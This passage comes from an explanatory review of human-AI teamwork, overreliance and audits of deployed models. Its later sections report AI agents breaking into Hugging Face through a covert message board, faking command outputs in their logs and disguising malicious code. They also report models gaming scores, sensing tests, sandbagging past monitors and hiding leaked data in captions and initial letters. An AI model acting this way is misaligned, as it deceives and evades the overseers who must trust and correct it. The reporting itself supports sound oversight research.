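The same correction failed on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the network kept using the background whatever settings the researchers tried. The biologist's judgement was just as sound for these photographs, but healthy and infected leaves differ most at wavelengths that an ordinary camera does not record, so the network had much less to use in place of the agar.

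## Experiments in which people and models decide together

A repaired model still makes mistakes, so the people who use it must decide case by case whether to accept its answer. Researchers usually study this by giving people cases with known answers, with and without the model's help, and counting how many they get right. Whether the help counts as a success depends on whether the result is compared with people alone or with the model alone. If people alone are right 70% of the time, the model alone 85%, and people with the model's help 80%, the model has helped them, but they would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

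### Errors fixed and right answers spoiled

Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let r be the share of those cases in which the person's final answer is right too, and s the share of the model's errors on which her final answer is right anyway. Then

team accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·s

The model alone scores p, so the team does better only if p·r + (1 − p)·s > p. Subtracting p·r from both sides gives

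(1 − p)·s > p·(1 − r)

The left side is the share of cases in which she corrects the model's error, and the right side is the share in which she changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose a person reviewing a model's answers changes 5% of the correct ones to wrong ones. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, she spoils 4 correct answers on average and must fix more than 4 of the 20 errors to improve overall accuracy. If the model is right in 95 cases, she spoils 4.75 on average and must fix more than 95% of the 5 errors. A reviewer who spoils and fixes answers at the same rates with both models can therefore improve the mediocre model's results but make the good model's results worse.

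Overreliance means a low s. If she accepts everything, r is 1, s is 0 and the team is as accurate as the model. Underreliance lowers r. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, and the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. With more possible answers, she can replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, so s depends on her knowledge of the task as well as her caution.

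### Corrections by a program that knows the answers

Concept bottleneck models seem well suited to raising s, because a person can see which concept the model got wrong, correct it and get a new answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and the second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from 112 concepts.

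Without corrections, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the X-rays and less accurate on the birds. Their error rate on the birds was between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert's help with a program that replaced some of the model's wrong concept values with the recorded ones, and accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

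This shows what a bottleneck model can do with perfect corrections, because the program knew the true value of every concept. For the birds, it also had information that nobody could get from the photograph. The original concept labels were unreliable, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, the researchers gave that label to every crow, including one whose wings were hidden. Each corrected value was therefore a hint about the species. The X-ray concepts did not have this problem, because radiologists had assessed each image separately.

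The sparrow model that Bogani and colleagues built from the same photographs shows how strong such hints can be. Given the recorded values of the model's six concepts, its second part correctly identified the species of all 59 test birds. Every bird of a species had the same six values, so the second part only had to tell two fixed descriptions apart.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether people could do what the program had done. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows after seeing three example pictures of each. The birds were unfamiliar, unlike emails, but anyone can check whether a chest has stripes, whereas email concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" are a matter of opinion.

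The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into four groups:

- no support
- the model's answer only
- its answer and the six concepts, shown as blue boxes if it had detected them and grey if it had not
- the same display, with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see whether the answer changed

Each person judged ten items, eight that the model had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified, so p was 0.8. Nobody learned whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate people in each group won £5. The instructions warned that blindly trusting the system could lead to errors.

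| | No support | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the two rows above them and could be off by four or five points because of rounding. For the last group, r was 0.89 and s was 0.60, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.83. Per 100 birds, these people corrected 12 of the model's 20 errors and changed about 9 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones.

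All three kinds of support made people significantly more accurate on the emails than no support. On the birds, only the two that showed concepts did. But in neither experiment were people who saw concepts significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the model's answer. The best groups scored three percentage points above the model's 80% accuracy, and the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

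The bottom row shows that, for birds the model got wrong, people without support were right more often than any of the groups with support. Some people seem to have abandoned a correct judgement because of the model's answer, though none of these differences was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The email teams' 80% also came from a mix of items that favored them in the comparison with the model alone, because the researchers chose it so that everyone would meet some errors. The email model was right on 92.3% of its full test set. People who saw its answer and the concepts corrected 68% of its errors (s) and kept about 87% of its right answers (r). At those rates they would be right on about 86% of ordinary emails, well below the model alone, and correcting every error would raise that only to 88%. They might overturn fewer right answers on ordinary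 emails, though, since the study left out many easy ones.

The bird experiment may understate how much the model helped, because the unaided people who remained in the comparison were probably more attentive than average. The researchers excluded 196 people for failing attention checks, and 130 of these were in the unaided group, perhaps because people with no text to read overlooked the instructions hidden on the screen.

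### The people who clicked

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the birds). The others were more likely to change a concept that the model had got wrong than one it had got right. On the birds, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and on the emails they changed 22% and 9%. But at least two thirds of the wrong concepts stayed wrong, whereas a simulated expert could correct them all.

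People were right on 88% of the birds when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not. Excluding people who never clicked raises accuracy in the interactive bird group from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. Their r was 0.91 and their s was 0.65. On the emails, people were no more accurate when they changed a concept than when they did not.

People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it cannot explain the whole gain, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email experiment did not improve accuracy as much. Their bird results give more reason to doubt the gain than this suggests. If the whole interactive group scored 83% and the clickers 86%, the 30 people who never clicked scored about 77%. The group that could not change the concepts saw the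 same information as these 30 people but scored 82%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the people who never clicked paid less attention, and removing inattentive people from only one group will make that group look better.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models help only when the task is hard enough for people to feel unsure, the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and people interact with the model. The third condition rests on the comparison just described. The first two come from comparing two experiments that differed in both task difficulty and the kind of concepts used, so either condition could be unnecessary.

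Corrections may have failed to help with the emails for a simpler reason. When the researchers gave the second part of the email model the recorded value of every concept, its accuracy on the full test set was 93%, compared with 92.3% when it used the values the model had detected itself. Correcting the concepts could therefore barely improve accuracy, however well people did it. The recorded values were also doubtful, because language models had produced them. When two of the researchers labelled the study's items by hand, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails.

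The effect of a correction can also be harder to predict than the blue and grey boxes make it look. The model calculates its answer from how strongly it detected each concept, and a click sets the concept to full strength in the opposite direction.

### Clinicians and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) had already reported two smaller studies of concept interventions by real people. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged whether ten pictures showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on seven. All 12 participants could change the model's concepts, and half also saw heat maps.

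The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the model's first answer 77.5% of the time. These two figures are enough to estimate r and s, because with two possible diagnoses

agreement = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − s)

Adding this to the team's accuracy gives 2·p·r + (1 − p). With p = 0.7, p·r is (0.783 + 0.775 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.63. So r, the share of the model's right answers that the clinicians kept, is about 0.90, and s, the share of its errors that they fixed, is about 0.51. This put the clinicians eight points above the model. But the study had no group without the model, and experienced clinicians might have done as well alone.

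Clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the pictures for which they had changed a concept and 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues argue that changing concepts helped clinicians adjust their trust to the model's accuracy of 70%, while those who changed nothing trusted it too much. Anyone who agrees with such a model on 82% of cases must be accepting some wrong answers. But agreeing on 66% doesn't show good judgement either, because those cases could still include the model's wrong answers. The clinicians may also have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Those who changed concepts were about as accurate (78.6%) as those who never did (78.0%).

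In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack each. From the second game on, a model recommended a move. Furby and colleagues gave half the players a model that chose the best move in 98.9% of test hands. The other half had a model that chose it in 81.3%, because its training cards had differently drawn aces and sevens. Within each half, one group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw concepts such as the player's card total, a third could change the concepts, and a fourth had heat maps as well.

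Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did. They agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves for which they changed something and on 77.1% of all other moves. However, a move counted as agreement if it matched either the model's original recommendation or the one it gave after the player's changes. On the moves with changes, players matched the original recommendation only 76.7% of the time. Some had altered the model's inputs until it recommended the move they preferred, rather than being persuaded by its original recommendation.

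That may also explain why trust was sometimes misplaced. With the accurate model, players who changed concepts agreed with the model more but did not choose better moves than players who left the concepts alone. A recommendation that a player has steered is no longer an independent second opinion. Players' changes made the accurate model's recommendations worse but sometimes improved those of the less accurate model. Neither study found a significant gain in accuracy from changing concepts.

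Just seeing the concepts helped somewhat more. With the accurate model, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time if they saw concepts and 84.6% if they saw only the recommendation. With the other model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The difference is barely significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and each group had only 13 players. Both groups with the accurate model would have chosen the best move more often by always following its recommendation.

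The simulation by Koh and colleagues also assumed that people change concepts to correct them. In the experiments, the researchers classified only 83 of the players' 243 changes and 48 of the clinicians' 93 as corrections. Most of the rest were tests of how the model would respond, which may teach people about the model but can leave it with worse information. The interface may have encouraged such testing, since players used sliders between 0 and 1 even for plain facts about the cards. Changes generally made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers, perhaps because the model gave weight to concepts other than the ones people noticed.

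### The pattern across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction. A g of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

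People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended strongly on which of the two that was. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

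| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In the formula, they have a high s without a low r. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI, so they change right answers to wrong ones about as readily as they correct wrong ones.

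By that rule, the participants with support in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues should have done worse than the model, since people scored 73% and 76% alone and the model scored 80%. Most of the groups with support instead scored slightly above the model, because people were often right when it was wrong. The unaided group scored about 69% on the birds the model got wrong. The averages in a meta-analysis cannot show how much people's errors overlap with the model's.

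Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used AI that predates current language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers but stays clearly negative.

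AI systems selected and read the papers for this update, so some of the data may be wrong. A model from a different company re-examined 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first selection decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were just as small, and the researchers call for larger, independent checks. Published papers also lag behind the technology, so many of the results come from weaker models than people now use. A stronger model raises p, so people have fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

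The earlier analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the update found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. But explanations can produce this gain just by persuading people to follow a model that performs better than they do. The update did not establish that explanations help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and its comparisons between kinds of study are exploratory.

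### Reducing overreliance

Most remedies for overreliance try to make people warier, which also leads them to reject some right answers. By the formula, each point lost from r cancels four points gained in s if the model is right 80% of the time, and nineteen points if it is right 95% of the time. A fall in overreliance therefore doesn't prove that a remedy works.

Showing concepts is one remedy for which both effects are known. When Bogani and colleagues' model got an email wrong, people were right 68% of the time if they saw its concepts and 55% if they saw only its answer. Showing the concepts lowered r by only about a point. On the birds, the same kind of display seems to have made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Also letting people change the concepts may have partly reversed this, but the differences between the bird groups with support are too small to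 be sure.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports in its review of earlier research that explanations reduced overreliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes less effort than solving it, but checking a melanoma diagnosis means examining the picture as carefully as if there were no model.

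Other remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen, for example by having people write down their own answer before they see the model's. *AI Watchdog* reports that these work more reliably than explanations for single decisions, but that three of them failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may well need them most. Asking for an answer first also means that someone must work through every case, which loses much of the time the model was supposed to save.

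A forcing function can also make people doubt good work. In a study of AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) therefore counted both overreliance, when participants missed an error in the AI's plan or draft, and underreliance, when they objected to a plan or draft without errors. One forcing function seemed to make people more accurate, but its advantage was not uniform once the analysis allowed for differences between participants.

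*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to accept a model's wrong answer when it began with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Such wording can improve decisions only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If the model hedges every answer equally, people will learn either to ignore the hedging or to distrust every answer.

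In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never said they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without access, yet nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. Financial rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people consult the AI less, follow it less and answer more accurately, but these people still said they didn't know far less often than people without access.

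Because the advice was always wrong, p was zero in this experiment and the team's accuracy was s. Ignoring the AI was the best strategy, so we cannot tell from this study how much good advice people would have rejected under the same incentives. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, where the model was mostly right and people could win money for accuracy, many still followed the model when it was wrong.

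People and AI can also divide the work, so that people don't have to check every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that in more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but with so few experiments the result could easily be due to chance. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, though those studies may differ from the others in other ways too.

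Suppose a model is right on 63 of the 70 cases it is confident about and 17 of the 30 it is unsure of, or 80% overall. If a person decides the 30 unsure cases alone and gets 21 right, the total rises to 84%. She studies 30 cases instead of 100 and can't change any of the model's correct confident answers to wrong ones. But she never sees its seven confident errors. A model that recognises pneumonia by a hospital's marker may be most confident when the marker points to the wrong answer, and dividing the work by confidence would keep those cases from the person who could notice the error.

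## Case reports of failures found in working systems

One of the best-known reports of people catching a failure before it could harm anyone also involves pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, their AUC (the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts why the project still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

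### A rule about asthma

One of the less accurate programs in the project wrote what it learned as rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But if hospitals used a model that had learned this pattern to help decide whom to admit, they could send these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

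Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care. Without it, 25% of them would die. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients is accurate on the held-out patients, since they also got intensive care. Changing the prediction to 25% would make the model safer but lower its test score. In the slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to choose a treatment.

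The explanation for the rule came from knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. No experiment confirmed this explanation, and running one would have meant withholding care. No one found the rule inside the neural networks either, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it from the same data. They knew several ways to fix the problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but a person could fix it just by changing the weight for asthma.

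Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a score. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The model adds these terms, so a person can look at each one on its own graph and redraw it if it is wrong. The 46 features and ten pairs produced 56 graphs. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are harder to read.

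The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care, but say that this needs further investigation. In a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds heart disease. He believes that the neural network of the 1990s had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the program that wrote rules had not produced any about them.

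The graphs also exposed oddities in the data. The model seemed unable to distinguish between heart rates from 40 to 120 because staff had entered normal rates as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate in that range. In his slides, Caruana advises readers to be wary of sudden jumps at round numbers, such as particular ages, because these nearly always come from human habits or policies. Readers still need to know the field, because the graphs show cancer raising the risk and asthma lowering it but don't indicate that only the asthma pattern would be dangerous in use.

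### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

The source tag on horse photographs was a simpler problem to confirm. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. To explain an answer, the researchers divided the model's output score among the pixels of the picture and drew the shares as a heat map. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Schramowski and colleagues later trained a network to ignore this tag.

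Nobody had noticed the tag, because test scores didn't reveal it and people rarely look through thousands of photographs. The researchers edited pictures to check the heat maps. When they cut the tag out, the older model's horse score fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits were necessary because Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a tag that a model ignores.

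Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces. Hiding the face, which was the same kind of test as cutting out the tag, left him unable to answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also built a program that groups heat maps by similarity, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For the horse pictures, it found four groups: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also found a problem in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. Aeroplane photographs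 mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's answers.

An explanation isn't always necessary to find such a fault. Another network in the study scored better than people at a pinball video game, and its heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. The researchers then watched those games and saw the network nudge the table so that the ball scored over and over, which a real machine would penalise. Anyone who had watched the network play would have seen this too, so the heat maps mainly helped the researchers choose which games to watch.

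### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays. The teams had usually gotten their X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. The models did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

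An ordinary test revealed that drop, which would have been enough to stop a hospital from using the models. The explanations showed why it happened. Heat maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the X-ray. A second network, trained to turn an uninfected patient's X-ray into one that looked infected, altered text markers as well as the lungs. When the researchers swapped markers between X-rays by hand, the models' outputs changed. They warn that testing at another hospital is not enough, since a shortcut may happen to work there too.

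Some visual features are hard to mark on a heat map because they cover the whole picture or have no obvious name. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless growths that look like them. An image generator altered a picture until a classifier changed its answer. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers relied partly on pigment patterns that dermatologists use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

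Each altered picture is a small experiment that changes the classifier's output. But the generator can change several things at once. If it makes the pigment darker and the colour warmer, the new output doesn't show which change mattered, and a dermatologist may notice only the one with a medical meaning. An ordinary accuracy test could reveal that a classifier fails on pictures from a different camera, but only a comparison of the original and altered pictures, or a lucky guess, would suggest colour balance as the reason.

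### Language models that recognise a test

An important way that testing a language model can fail is that the model may recognise the test. If it behaves well only for that reason, its score is no guide to how it will behave in use. The simplest evidence of this recognition is in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of a model it released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 41.1% of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo does not count such low rates as substantial evidence of good behaviour.

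The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly. It often wrote that its environment might be simulated. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only targets that it correctly took for fakes. But the institute could not tell how much this belief influenced its behaviour, since the written statements did not show the belief's effect.

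Researchers can test that effect by intervening inside the model, as Anthropic describes in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Its researchers compared the model's internal features at different stages of training and found that features for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger on prompts meant to test the model's behaviour. When they suppressed such features while the model ran, it misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on them.

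Ordinary testing had already given a reason to look, because the model sometimes remarked that it was being tested. The internal features added evidence that this suspicion affected its behaviour. That evidence is incomplete, because a feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice that a request is harmful. Suppressing it could therefore make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. Anthropic's own researchers carried out the intervention, and outsiders cannot repeat it without access to the model's weights.

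Internal features have also helped explain why models make things up. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic reports that one of its Claude models declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. When the researchers activated those features on a question about Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model, the model claimed that he played chess. This suggests that a model may invent facts about a person when it recognises the name but knows little else about them. Testing the model's answers alone would not have revealed this cause. Again, the developer checked its own explanation. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and that people need hours to understand the result even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

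These cases are far from showing that reading internal features finds dangerous behaviour that other methods would miss. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of this kind suit the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also report a growing demand in the field for claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong. An intervention on a closed model only partly meets that demand, because only the developer can run the experiment that could prove its claim wrong.

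### Reading 70,000 messages after an incident

The largest investigation of a natural failure so far relied on text instead of internal features. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

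The benchmark's scores would have been misleading. Many agents had impossible tasks, and some found how to work out the expected answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answers, so these agents could have received full marks. They held back because they wrongly believed that a second check would include the record of how they got the answers. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

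The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. The model searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, then listed the most relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones and wrote more than a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked passages by hand where they could.

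The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first reader did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the concern might be exaggerated because other agents had approved the submission.

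There was also a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not notice the model lying about its findings but isn't confident that it would have noticed such lies. Even so, the investigators say they could not have studied the incident in the time they had without AI help.

They were more successful at measuring how much they had missed. During their second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in the 285 or so transcripts they had at the time. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI readers traced 93 to the exact action that had produced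 them and another six to a likely author. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, though a sample of this size is also compatible with about 95%.

The investigators learned from the fuller set, and only on their third visit, that some agents had faked parts of their own records by making a command appear to return something it had not. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A search designed to find such fakes found them in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed at least one that the investigators knew about. All the fakes they saw were small, obvious trials, but METR cannot rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to find.

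The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not change the situation and run it again, as CHIVE does with prompts, and had to rely on what the agents had written. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address it, work that could take weeks or months.

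OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced how it handled drafting and redactions, though it stands by its findings. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

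### Less to read in the written reasoning

METR's investigators could at least read the agents' chains of thought. Three weeks after they had received all the data for the attack report, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less information about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

To measure this, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done in a task, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. The monitor saw either the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or everything. It did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought, and it generally did worse when it saw everything, but it did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and final output.

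Astra's better score for actions is only partly good news. In one task, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding them. It put them in conspicuous blocks of code, while GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in places such as captions and the first letters of lines. OpenAI does not think Astra intended to hide less.

Most of the decline comes from Astra's reasoning being shorter and more often empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, the gap nearly closed in several tasks but not in two others. In one of those two, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of it. This is the plausible but unfaithful kind of explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, so a monitor may have nothing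 to read. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning in unrelated text.

OpenAI does not yet know why Astra's control over its own reasoning increased during training. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning, and quite confident that the model's architecture is not responsible. Astra uses looped transformers, which run a network's layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts who worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

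OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and the findings on deliberate evasion come from cases in which OpenAI asked for it. But a company has little reason to exaggerate findings like these. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought, and the system card mentions monitoring activations as an option. The activation readers tested in CHIVE failed to improve predictions, so they would have to become much better to meet that need.

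### Missed failures and false leads

We can't calculate from these reports what share of failures people find. We know about the misses only because someone searched again with another method: a readable model for the chest-pain pattern, a grouping program for the aeroplane pictures and a more specific search for the faked records. We don't know how many failures both searches missed.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of failures. If one team finds ten failures, another finds eight, and four are on both lists, the first team has found half of the second team's failures. It has therefore probably found about half of all failures, which suggests a total of 20, with six still unknown. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same failures, as teams with similar tools are likely to do. METR could measure its coverage in much the same way because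 it had two records of the same events, the message board and the transcripts. A hospital that examines a single model with a single tool can't make this estimate because it has no second set of findings to compare.

False leads are even harder to count, because researchers rarely publish them. Lapuschkin and colleagues report the tag and the aeroplane edges, but not how many other odd heat maps they investigated without finding a fault. METR does say that many claims from one open-ended search of the transcripts did not hold up, and that most of the 351 messages sorted into one category were probably there by mistake. A tool that led to ten confirmed failures could have produced 12 suspicious findings or 500, and a developer with one week to examine a model would want it only if the number were 12. Researchers can count false leads in studies with planted faults, but those counts cover only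 faults that were made deliberately.

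## Experiments that teach people what a model has learned

An unfamiliar pattern in a model may be something true that people had missed, rather than a fault or a false lead, and in that case they can try to learn it. Chess is a convenient place to test whether they can, because researchers can check answers with programs far stronger than any person, and centuries of play give a fair idea of what people already know.

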